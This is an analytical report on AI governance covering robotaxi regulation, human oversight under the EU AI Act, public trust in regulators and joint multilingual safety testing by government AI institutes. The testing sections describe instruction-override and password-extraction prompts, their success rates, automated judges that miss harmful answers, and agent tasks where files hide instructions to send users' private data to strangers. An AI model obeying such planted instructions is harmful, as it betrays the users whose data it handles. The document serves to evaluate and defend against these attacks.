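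Regulators in both countries stepped in without waiting for crash rates to rise or for anyone to report an injury. The two countries differ more in how much the public can learn afterwards. Californians know what Waymo's cars did and what the company has to prove, although the ban had been in force for six days before the press reported it. In Wuhan, an official promised in April to publish the findings of an investigation, but by September Baidu had still not disclosed the exact cause of the failure or how it had fixed the problem. A Wuhan resident deciding whether to ride again has little to go on beyond their judgment of the company and the regulator.

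### Letting public trust set the pace

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, delaying them until people trust them means more people die in crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin studied Waymo's data and found a reduction in serious crashes large enough to count as a public health breakthrough. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

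In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles, and the company's estimate of the serious crashes they had avoided rose from 35 to 55. A six-month pause would therefore have caused about 20 more serious crashes if average human drivers had covered the same distance. The true number was probably lower, because some passengers would have taken a bus and, as Hubbard reports, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If only half of the 100 million miles replaced human driving, the pause would have caused about nine more serious crashes.

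Adoption that follows trust can be too fast as well as too slow. A system with twice the human death rate still has a 28% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death. Where people are inclined to trust AI and the company publishes no crash counts, such a system could expand for a long time before anyone noticed the danger. The people harmed would include some who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians and road workers.

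A better argument for heeding public trust is that people who share the road with robotaxis should have some say over them. Residents may object to blocked streets, lost driving jobs or a company that hides its mistakes, and those concerns remain however many miles the cars drive safely. A company that expands despite public opposition may also lose its permits after one bad crash, which would end the safety benefits of its cars.

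These are reasons to consult people and to make companies disclose more, but they do not make trust a good measure of danger. A regulator in the United States who waited for fear to subside would have delayed a service that reduces injuries, and a regulator in China who relied on public enthusiasm would not have learned how the cars behave when they lose their connection.

### Pacing by the local safety record

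Regulators could instead let a service grow as its record in each place improves. This is impractical for deaths, because a city would need hundreds of millions of miles of its own, but it works for injuries. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Average human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time. They would have had about 55 crashes with any injury, and Waymo had about seven. Chance can't explain that difference, so a few million miles are enough for a useful local test.

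A safety record is evidence only for the cities and types of road it covers. Waymo's crash rates exclude freeways, so its success on surface streets doesn't show that its cars can handle freeway construction zones. California's order reflects this by banning the cars only where they had failed. Waymo's totals also combine every software version it has used, and a faulty update could immediately make an excellent record out of date.

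Some failures barely affect crash rates. The statistics above assume that crashes are independent, but a hundred cars that stop together share one cause. The Wuhan cars had driven a very long way without such a breakdown, and because nobody was hurt, a hundred stranded cars would add nothing to an injury rate. Regulators have to test for shared failures directly, for example by cutting a fleet's connection on a closed track, before they allow the fleet to grow.

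Setting a safety threshold for expansion also requires a choice that can't be made from data alone. Waymo says that its comparisons with human drivers do not establish what is safe enough. The average it uses includes drunk and tired drivers, and a city might reasonably ask a robotaxi to match a sober, attentive one. Residents could help choose that standard and decide how quickly a company must report its failures, with crash data used to determine whether the company has met the standard.

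All of this requires both crash counts and mileage. Apollo Go began road tests in Switzerland in June 2026 and in London in July, and it plans to carry passengers in London in 2027. British and Swiss regulators could require it to disclose its injury crashes and driverless kilometers in China as a condition of any permit, well before they agree on common standards with other governments.

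## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and public trust in regulators

Regulators can judge a robotaxi by its crashes, but many AI systems only advise a person, who then decides whom to hire or who gets a loan. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies on these people to catch a system's mistakes. This protects the public only if the people deciding can tell when the system is wrong. Whether the public accepts this arrangement depends instead on how much it trusts those who make and enforce the rules.

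### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, while Annex I covers AI built into products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety rules. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

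- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context. The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them would catch 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 49% of false matches will get past both (0.7 × 0.7). If they tend to make the same mistakes, for example on blurred photos, up to 70% will get through, as many as with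 one checker. Police and border authorities don't have to follow the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how companies can comply. Companies must already support AI literacy among staff who work with AI.

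### When overriding a system helps

Article 14 in effect calls for calibrated trust from overseers, but the only reliance error it mentions is relying too much. An overseer who heeds that warning may override more advice, both good and bad.

Suppose a system recommends one of two options and picks the better one a share *a* of the time. An overseer overrides a share *w* of its wrong recommendations and a share *r* of its right ones. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the overseer corrects more mistakes than they add:

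(1 − *a*)*w* > *ar*, or *w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If a system is right 90 times in 100, an overseer reduces errors only by being more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. An overseer who overrides 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones is only six times as likely. In 1,000 decisions, that overseer corrects 30 of the system's 100 mistakes but turns 45 good decisions into bad ones, so the errors rise from 100 to 115. More accurate systems are harder to improve by overriding them. For a system that is right 98 times in 100, the required ratio is 49. Oversight can still be worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents are much worse than the ones it adds, such as when it stops a few illegal rejections but leads to some weaker hires.

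Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias. A provider can display an on-screen warning, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must review per hour.

### Professionals who oversee advice on hiring and lending

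The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources, 708 in Germany and 703 in Italy.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

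Each of the 1,411 professionals chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The generic AI strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not. The warning about the generic AI is more specific than the general awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for.

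The warning made no measurable difference to reliance. The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and they followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows what they earned on average and what they would have earned by always following the AI, measured in points repaid for banking and correct sums for hiring.

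| | Applicant chosen | Applicant recommended by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Banking, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Banking, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Professionals without AI chose applicants no better than chance, and AI advice did not improve their choices. The table probably overstates how much they lost by ignoring the AI, because the researchers trained the models on the same applicants.

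The professionals discriminated even though they relied little on the AI. The generic AI made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. It also shifted their choices towards men, although accounts of the size of this shift differ. Without AI, the professionals tended to favor women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the experiment, states that the generic AI turned this preference into discrimination against women. The full report's detailed analysis describes such a reversal only among male professionals, and a smaller bias against men overall.

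An overseer who overrides half of all recommendations, without regard to which ones are discriminatory, still accepts about half of the discriminatory ones. The results for gender also show why judging oversight only by its outcome is risky. If a system favors men and its overseers favor women, the final decisions can look balanced, but that balance will disappear when either the system or the overseers change.

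Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. If so, the warning in Article 14 is about the wrong error for people like these. But the professionals had no feedback on their choices, and each saw only one of the two versions of the AI. Someone who had used both might have learned to treat them differently. Predicting how well a stranger will add up numbers is also unlike most hiring decisions, so experience in human resources may not have helped much.

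In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they make such decisions at work. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. A right to override is of limited use to people who don't know when to use it or expect their employer to disapprove.

### Germany and Italy compared

The German and Italian professionals reported relying on the AI about equally. Their average answers differed by 0.1 points in each profession, and given the sample sizes, a true difference of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The two groups had quite different backgrounds. In banking, 81% of the Germans and 43% of the Italians had a master's degree or higher, and 32% of the Germans and 7% of the Italians had never used a decision support system at work.

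Similar answers don't prove similar behavior, though. Professionals who reported relying more on the AI were not measurably more likely to follow it, and self-reports were also a poor guide to behavior in the drone experiment.

The two countries differed most clearly in whom people favored. When asked, Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italian ones. When choosing without AI, Italian professionals did not discriminate by nationality but German professionals favored Germans, and the fair AI did not change this. Gaudeul and colleagues are inconsistent about which group the generic AI influenced more. They write in one passage that it increased bias against Italian applicants most among Italian professionals, and in another that it influenced Germans more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that overseers in both countries failed to correct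 the AI than that overseers in one country failed more.

### Testing whether oversight works

Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and operators who took over from autonomous cars in danger. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

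The results vary, so adding a person doesn't necessarily make a system safer. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposed that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of how well overseers perform. The oversight in the hiring experiment would have passed a checklist confirming that a system has a stop button and that staff have read a warning about automation bias.

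A trial could measure the rates *w* and *r* by planting known mistakes among real recommendations and counting how many the overseers override. With 100 planted mistakes and a true override rate of 30%, the estimate would usually be within nine percentage points. That would be precise enough to identify an overseer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank two similar overseers. The trial would also have to count how often overseers reject good advice, because otherwise a company could pass by telling its staff to override nearly everything.

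Oversight can win public acceptance without any such evidence. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a person is overseeing it.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Surveys measure acceptance of regulators more often than acceptance of the people who check individual decisions. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that in 2025, a median of 55% of people across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

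In an Ipsos survey included in Stanford's AI Index, 81% of respondents in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States.

Trust in the EU to regulate AI varied widely between member states that share the same law. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* puts it at around 70% in Germany and the Netherlands and around 40% in Italy and Greece. Yet professionals in Germany and Italy reported relying on AI to the same extent. Differences in how well the Act's rules for high-risk AI worked can't explain the gap, because those rules didn't apply anywhere when Pew asked. People may have been judging the EU by its record in other areas.

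In Greece, almost twice as many people trust the EU to regulate AI as trust their own country to do so. The Act leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities, so Greeks will depend on the less trusted of the two to apply the EU's rules.

People who have a favorable view of a government are much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Trust also tends to be higher among people who are enthusiastic about AI. Among Greeks who were mainly excited about AI, 62% trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned.

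Party loyalty has a similar effect in the United States. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a survey in February 2026, describes this as a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. Some of the change may be reasonable, because a new administration can regulate differently, and Republicans and Democrats may want different things from it. But a change in the regulator's competence is unlikely to explain the reversal.

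### The 2026 results for China

Pew asked about foreign regulators again between February and June 2026, this time in 12 countries and regions, according to *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. In the seven middle-income countries surveyed, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% the United States and 34% the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China was ahead of both in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

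The medians of 27% and 43% come from different sets of countries, so they do not show that trust in China rose by that much in a year. The 2025 survey included Japan (where 7% trusted China to regulate AI), the United States (13%) and ten European countries, most of which broadly distrusted it. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it in 2025. A median for middle-income countries alone would have been higher than 27% that year.

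Some of the difference may still be a real change. Miner (2026) reports in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* that views of China have recently improved while views of the United States have worsened. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, suggested that this probably affected the answers about AI. If so, China gained trust as a regulator of AI because people liked the country more, whether or not its AI rules had improved.

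### Accepted authority and deserved authority

Surveys can measure whether people accept a regulator (its descriptive legitimacy), but not whether it deserves to be accepted (its normative legitimacy). Judging normative legitimacy requires looking at the regulator itself, including whether it has a lawful mandate, finds serious errors, treats people equally and corrects its own mistakes.

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to place trust well rather than simply trust more. It is a mistake to trust a dishonest official or to refuse to trust an honest one. On this view, a government that wants more trust in its oversight of AI should first make the oversight trustworthy, then give people evidence they can use to judge it. O'Neill doubted that publishing more information would be enough, since people also need to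 be able to check and understand it. For example, thousands of pages of technical documents about a hiring system would not tell a rejected applicant whether anyone had really reviewed the decision.

O'Neill's argument applies the idea of calibration to institutions, but the comparison is limited because a regulator has no single error rate. Two people who know the same facts about a regulator can reasonably disagree over whether it deserves trust if one cares most about safety and the other about privacy or cheap credit.

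### High trust as a reason for light oversight

One might argue that a government can legitimately supervise AI lightly if its people trust it to handle AI, as 89% do in India. Trust has practical benefits, since a regulator can find as many faults with fewer inspections if people report problems and companies cooperate.

But people may trust a regulator because they assume it checks AI systems carefully. If the regulator then stops checking, it continues to benefit from their trust after removing the reason for it. In India, only 14% of adults had heard a lot about AI in 2025, so most of those who trusted the country to regulate AI probably knew little about what that involved.

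Majorities also can't waive protections that belong to individuals. The generic AI in the hiring experiment harmed Italian applicants by making professionals less likely to choose them. Even if nine in ten citizens had trusted the people in charge, a rejected applicant would have had the same complaint. Article 14 adjusts oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context, without mentioning how much people trust the system. This is better than basing oversight on trust, because a hiring system with the same error rate does the same harm to applicants in a trusting country as in a wary one.

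### Low trust as a reason to reject oversight

The opposite argument is that oversight is illegitimate where most people distrust the overseers. Consent of some kind is central to democratic authority. An agency without public confidence may also work badly, because people who expect it to ignore them will not report errors and companies may see little risk in defying it.

Low trust can also be evidence that something is wrong. If Greeks have seen other agencies apply the law unequally, their low expectations of an AI regulator are reasonable. That would be a reason to investigate the regulator and give people better ways to appeal. But a survey result alone can't show that the regulator is incompetent, because an inspector can find a real fault in a hiring system even if only 22% of the public expected that.

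People can distrust a regulator without wanting less regulation. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's 2026 survey of Americans, 67% lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% distrusted companies. Yet dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that in all 50 states, more people worried that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far. Removing oversight because people distrust the government would leave Americans dependent on companies that most of them also distrust.

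### Letting the public choose an acceptable risk

One could object on democratic grounds that experts should not decide whether public trust is well placed, because how much risk to accept is partly a question of values that people are entitled to answer for themselves. Even if two countries both judge a lending system's reliability correctly, one might accept more mistakes so that more people can get a quick decision, while the other might prefer slower decisions with more human review.

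This is a good reason for oversight to differ between countries, but surveys of trust in regulators don't measure how much risk people would accept. Pew asked whether people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively, not how many wrongful loan refusals they would accept in return for faster decisions. A person can trust the regulator and want very strict rules, or distrust it and not mind the risk. Elections, parliamentary debates and public consultations are better ways to choose a level of risk, provided people know what they are choosing.

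For a system that advises on loans, they would need to know how often it is wrong in their country and how often the bank's staff would be wrong without it. They would also need both override rates. In the earlier example, a bank could truthfully say that a person reviews every decision and corrects 30% of the system's mistakes, without mentioning that the reviews raise total errors from 100 to 115. The figures would have to cover groups such as women and foreign nationals separately, because a low average error rate can hide a high one for a minority. Someone other than the bank or the system's developer should check the figures.

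Even an informed majority could not legitimately choose a system that discriminates unlawfully against a minority, because the people accepting the risk would not be the ones bearing it. Within that limit, the choice belongs to the public, but people lack most of the information they need to make it. The postponement gives EU governments until December 2027 to run trials of human oversight in hiring and lending and publish the results before the duties take effect.

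## Joint testing of AI models by several governments, and common assurance standards

It is expensive to measure how often an AI system is wrong and whether people notice, so governments have reason to share the work. A network of government AI institutes has tried this by jointly testing the same models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nigeria, India and China are among the six countries where the Melbourne survey found the most trust in AI, and none of the six is a member.

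The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first in 2024, a pilot that the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a proof of concept. Larger exercises followed in February and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise.

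### Testing safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part of the February exercise, which Singapore led. Nine of the network's members took part, all except the United States. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but many of the method's difficulties would affect a test of any model.

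The full English test had 699 prompts. In 251 of them, the user tried to make the model ignore its instructions, for example by asking for a password it had been told to keep secret. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages had only part of the set.

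Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then graded the answers using a guide that Singapore wrote. Where they disagreed with the judge, the published scores use the human grades.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japan's own analysis, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

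The models were sometimes safer in other languages than in English. On privacy, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best language. Overall scores in French and English differed by only about one point, but the models handled requests for private information better in French and resisted manipulation better in English.

The exercise did not measure factual accuracy, although graders noted that invented or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

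### When the judge and the people disagreed

The judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Often the model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Japan's institute published enough detail to show how much this matters. These are the results for 400 Japanese prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property:

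| | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Number of those the judge also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable answers, according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the other's. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. Without human graders, both models would have looked safer than they were, and the gap between them would have shrunk from about 13 points to 7.5. The true disagreement between the judge and the graders may be larger, because the graders could see the judge's verdicts and may have deferred to them.

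A common pass mark is unfair if the judge misses more unacceptable answers in one language than in another. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are unacceptable in each of two languages, and the judge catches 50% of them in one and 90% in the other. It will report that 10% of answers are unacceptable in the first language and 18% in the second. If the limit is 15%, the model passes only in the first language, where the judge missed more.

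People do not have to grade every answer to prevent this. If 20% of answers are unacceptable, grading a random 400 by hand will usually give a figure within four percentage points of the true rate. The network's first shared guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

Human graders make mistakes too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes changed their minds on a second look. The Farsi and Telugu answers each had only one grader.

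### What a score in one language measures

A safety score for a language can partly reflect how a model behaves in another language. One model answered half of the Cantonese questions entirely in English and a further 42% entirely in Mandarin. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A good Telugu score may therefore largely reflect English safeguards, and would give little assurance to someone who reads only Telugu. Some other Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question.

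Translation can also change what a prompt tests. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used an innocent-sounding word that means "copy". Another prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so the prompt didn't describe anything illegal there. These are problems of measurement invariance, like those in the trust surveys, but they affect the measurement of reliability.

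Small differences in an answer can be dangerous even when the overall scores are close. When a user asked what to do about a neighbor who was making unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar in many ways but recommended speaking to the neighbor directly, and the judge marked it as acceptable.

### The exercise on AI agents

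The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity.

The fraud and data-leak tests gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests in which, for example, a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. All the tools were simulated.

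One model passed an average of about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but only for one of the two models. With 156 tasks, chance can move a score of 40% by nearly eight points either way. The scores also combine safety with skill, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to finish it. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The test itself caused some failures, because a tool could stop working if a name was translated in the task but not in the matching tool.

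Automated grading was less reliable than in the earlier exercise. One automated judge disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in February, when a different judge graded chatbot answers. Automated grading in a given language therefore needs to be checked again when the judge or the kind of task changes.

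The cybersecurity work showed that test settings can also affect results. Raising a setting that controls how random a model's output is lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Two laboratories that chose different settings could therefore disagree about which model was more capable, even if both ran the same tasks in English.

### Standards for organizations and tests for systems

None of these exercises produced a certificate that a company could show a customer. Standards bodies offer certificates, but the best-known AI standards mainly cover how an organization works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. An auditor can certify a company against it in any country, but two certified companies can sell chatbots with very different error rates.

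The EU is developing its own standards for the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them and the Commission then checks them against the law. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following it meet the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

The first of these, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system of an organization that provides AI systems, so it too concerns a process. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced on 19 October that it had listed the standard. A company can follow EN 18286 without showing that the people who oversee its system under Article 14 catch the system's mistakes.

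Other European standards are late. According to the Council of the EU, the deadline for the whole set moved from April 2025 to August 2026. A standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems was still a draft in the middle of the year, and its publication was planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if an earlier consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation will then have to wait for the standard's next version. Who writes the standards and how they handle objections affects the standards' legitimacy. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed, according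 to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Singapore has put more emphasis on testing systems. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot focuses on generative AI applications, according to CADE's *Singapore unveils new AI governance initiatives to strengthen global safety standards*. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* adds that the pilot is meant to shape future standards and help a market for independent testers grow. Such a test can find bad answers that an audit of the company's procedures might miss.

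Singapore also organized a challenge in which people from nine countries tried to break models' safeguards in ten Asia-Pacific languages. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that they succeeded more often in regional languages than in English.

### A medical chatbot sold to Swahili speakers

Suppose a medical chatbot passes a thorough assessment in English, including tests of its answers and a trial with patients. The developer then wants to sell it, unchanged, in a country where patients will use it in Swahili. The buyer could treat the evidence like this:

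| Evidence from the English assessment | What the buyer should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management and documentation | Accept it | The company and its records are the same |
| Encryption and access controls | Accept it if the servers are the same | They do not depend on the patient's language |
| Resistance to manipulation by users | Test again | Safeguards can be weaker in another language |
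| Medical accuracy | Test again | The model may know less or misread the question |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Test again | The model may refuse in English but partly comply in Swahili |
| How patients react to wrong advice | Study local patients | People may check or follow advice differently |
| Whether patients understand warnings | Study local patients | A correct translation can still be unclear |

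Security appears in two rows because only part of it carries over between languages. An auditor who has checked how the company encrypts its data doesn't need to check again for Swahili, but the Japanese results show why English tests of manipulation can't be relied on for other languages.

In the multilingual exercise, Kenya's institute found problems that would matter in a clinic. Some Swahili answers were partly or wholly in English, and others repeated the question or answered a different one. In one case, a model described some of the steps of an illegal act before saying it was illegal. The two models' Swahili scores differed by up to 31 points in some categories, so a good result for one model would not justify trusting another.

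Suppose the chatbot's medical answers are wrong 5% of the time in English. If errors increased by the average that Zhang and colleagues found for other languages, the rate in Swahili would be about 10%. The actual rate could be higher or lower, so someone has to measure it. If the buyer used an automated judge that missed half the mistakes, a true error rate of 10% would appear to be 5%, the same as in English.

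The harm also depends on whether patients follow the answers, as in the bilingual experiment. Suppose English-speaking patients follow 60% of wrong answers and Swahili-speaking patients follow 80%. Even if the developer makes the Swahili version as accurate as the English one, with five wrong answers in every 100, Swahili-speaking patients will follow four of those five, compared with three for English-speaking patients.

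To measure reliance, researchers could show local patients a chatbot's answers about imaginary illnesses, some of them wrong, and ask what they would do next. If 200 patients each saw one wrong answer, the measured share who followed it would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true rate, close enough to distinguish 60% from 80%. The researchers should also count how often patients reject good advice, since a chatbot that frightens people away from treatment also does harm. To test whether patients understand a warning, researchers could ask them to explain it in their own words, because patients who are only asked whether they understood might say yes out of politeness.

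The network's joint work does not yet cover this. In the multilingual and agent exercises, people graded the models' output but did not take part as users. The shared guide also leaves out "human uplift studies", which measure whether AI helps people do a task better, though NAAIMES says it may address them later.

### The case for a single certificate

A developer who sells in 30 countries would prefer one assessment to 30, and so might the customers who pay for the assessments. Even the modest multilingual exercise, with 699 prompts, two models and ten languages, could produce up to 14,000 answers to grade. Countries with few specialists might not manage such a test alone. All 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied depended on temporary resources, such as research grants or free computing credits from technology companies.

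Pooling results also makes rare faults easier to find. If a fault appears once in 10,000 answers on average, a country that tests 2,000 answers has an 18% chance of seeing it. Ten countries that test 2,000 each and share their results have an 86% chance. Pooling helps with faults that are the same everywhere, such as a flaw in the software that stores patients' data.

A single certificate works less well for faults that depend on language, and this is the main weakness of the case for full harmonization. A chatbot that is accurate in English but unreliable in Swahili is in effect two products, so patients in one country would be relying on evidence about the other product. If they were also inclined to trust AI, the certificate could make them less likely to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

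### The case for local rules

Countries also have different laws, medical services and ideas of what counts as harm, and their governments answer to different voters. Adan and colleagues argue that a country can take part in international tests without gaining control over them. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks for the agent exercise about fraud, such as phishing and impersonation. But there is no record that it ran any model, and the lead institute's framework determined how the tasks were scored. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

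The documents studied do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running models in the exercises either, so poverty alone cannot explain Kenya's smaller role. Still, a country that depends on others to run its tests may be unable to repeat them when a developer updates a model.

Governments may also want different things from shared methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote in February that the American institute would continue to advocate for US interests in the network and for high-quality measurement. Other members presumably have their own interests.

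Fully separate rules would have serious drawbacks, though. Governments could design tests that favor their own companies, and nobody could tell whether a score of 90% in one country was better than 85% in another. Small countries might fare worst if developers decided their markets were not worth a separate test.

### Common methods and local measurements

Governments could compromise by agreeing on how to test a system but measuring the results in each country where people use it. Suppose an assessment costs $60,000 for work that applies everywhere, such as auditing the company and building the test, and $40,000 for local testing. Ten separate assessments would cost $1 million, while one shared assessment with ten sets of local measurements would cost $460,000. If all ten countries relied on a single assessment done in one of them, it would cost $100,000, but the other nine would have no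 evidence about their own users.

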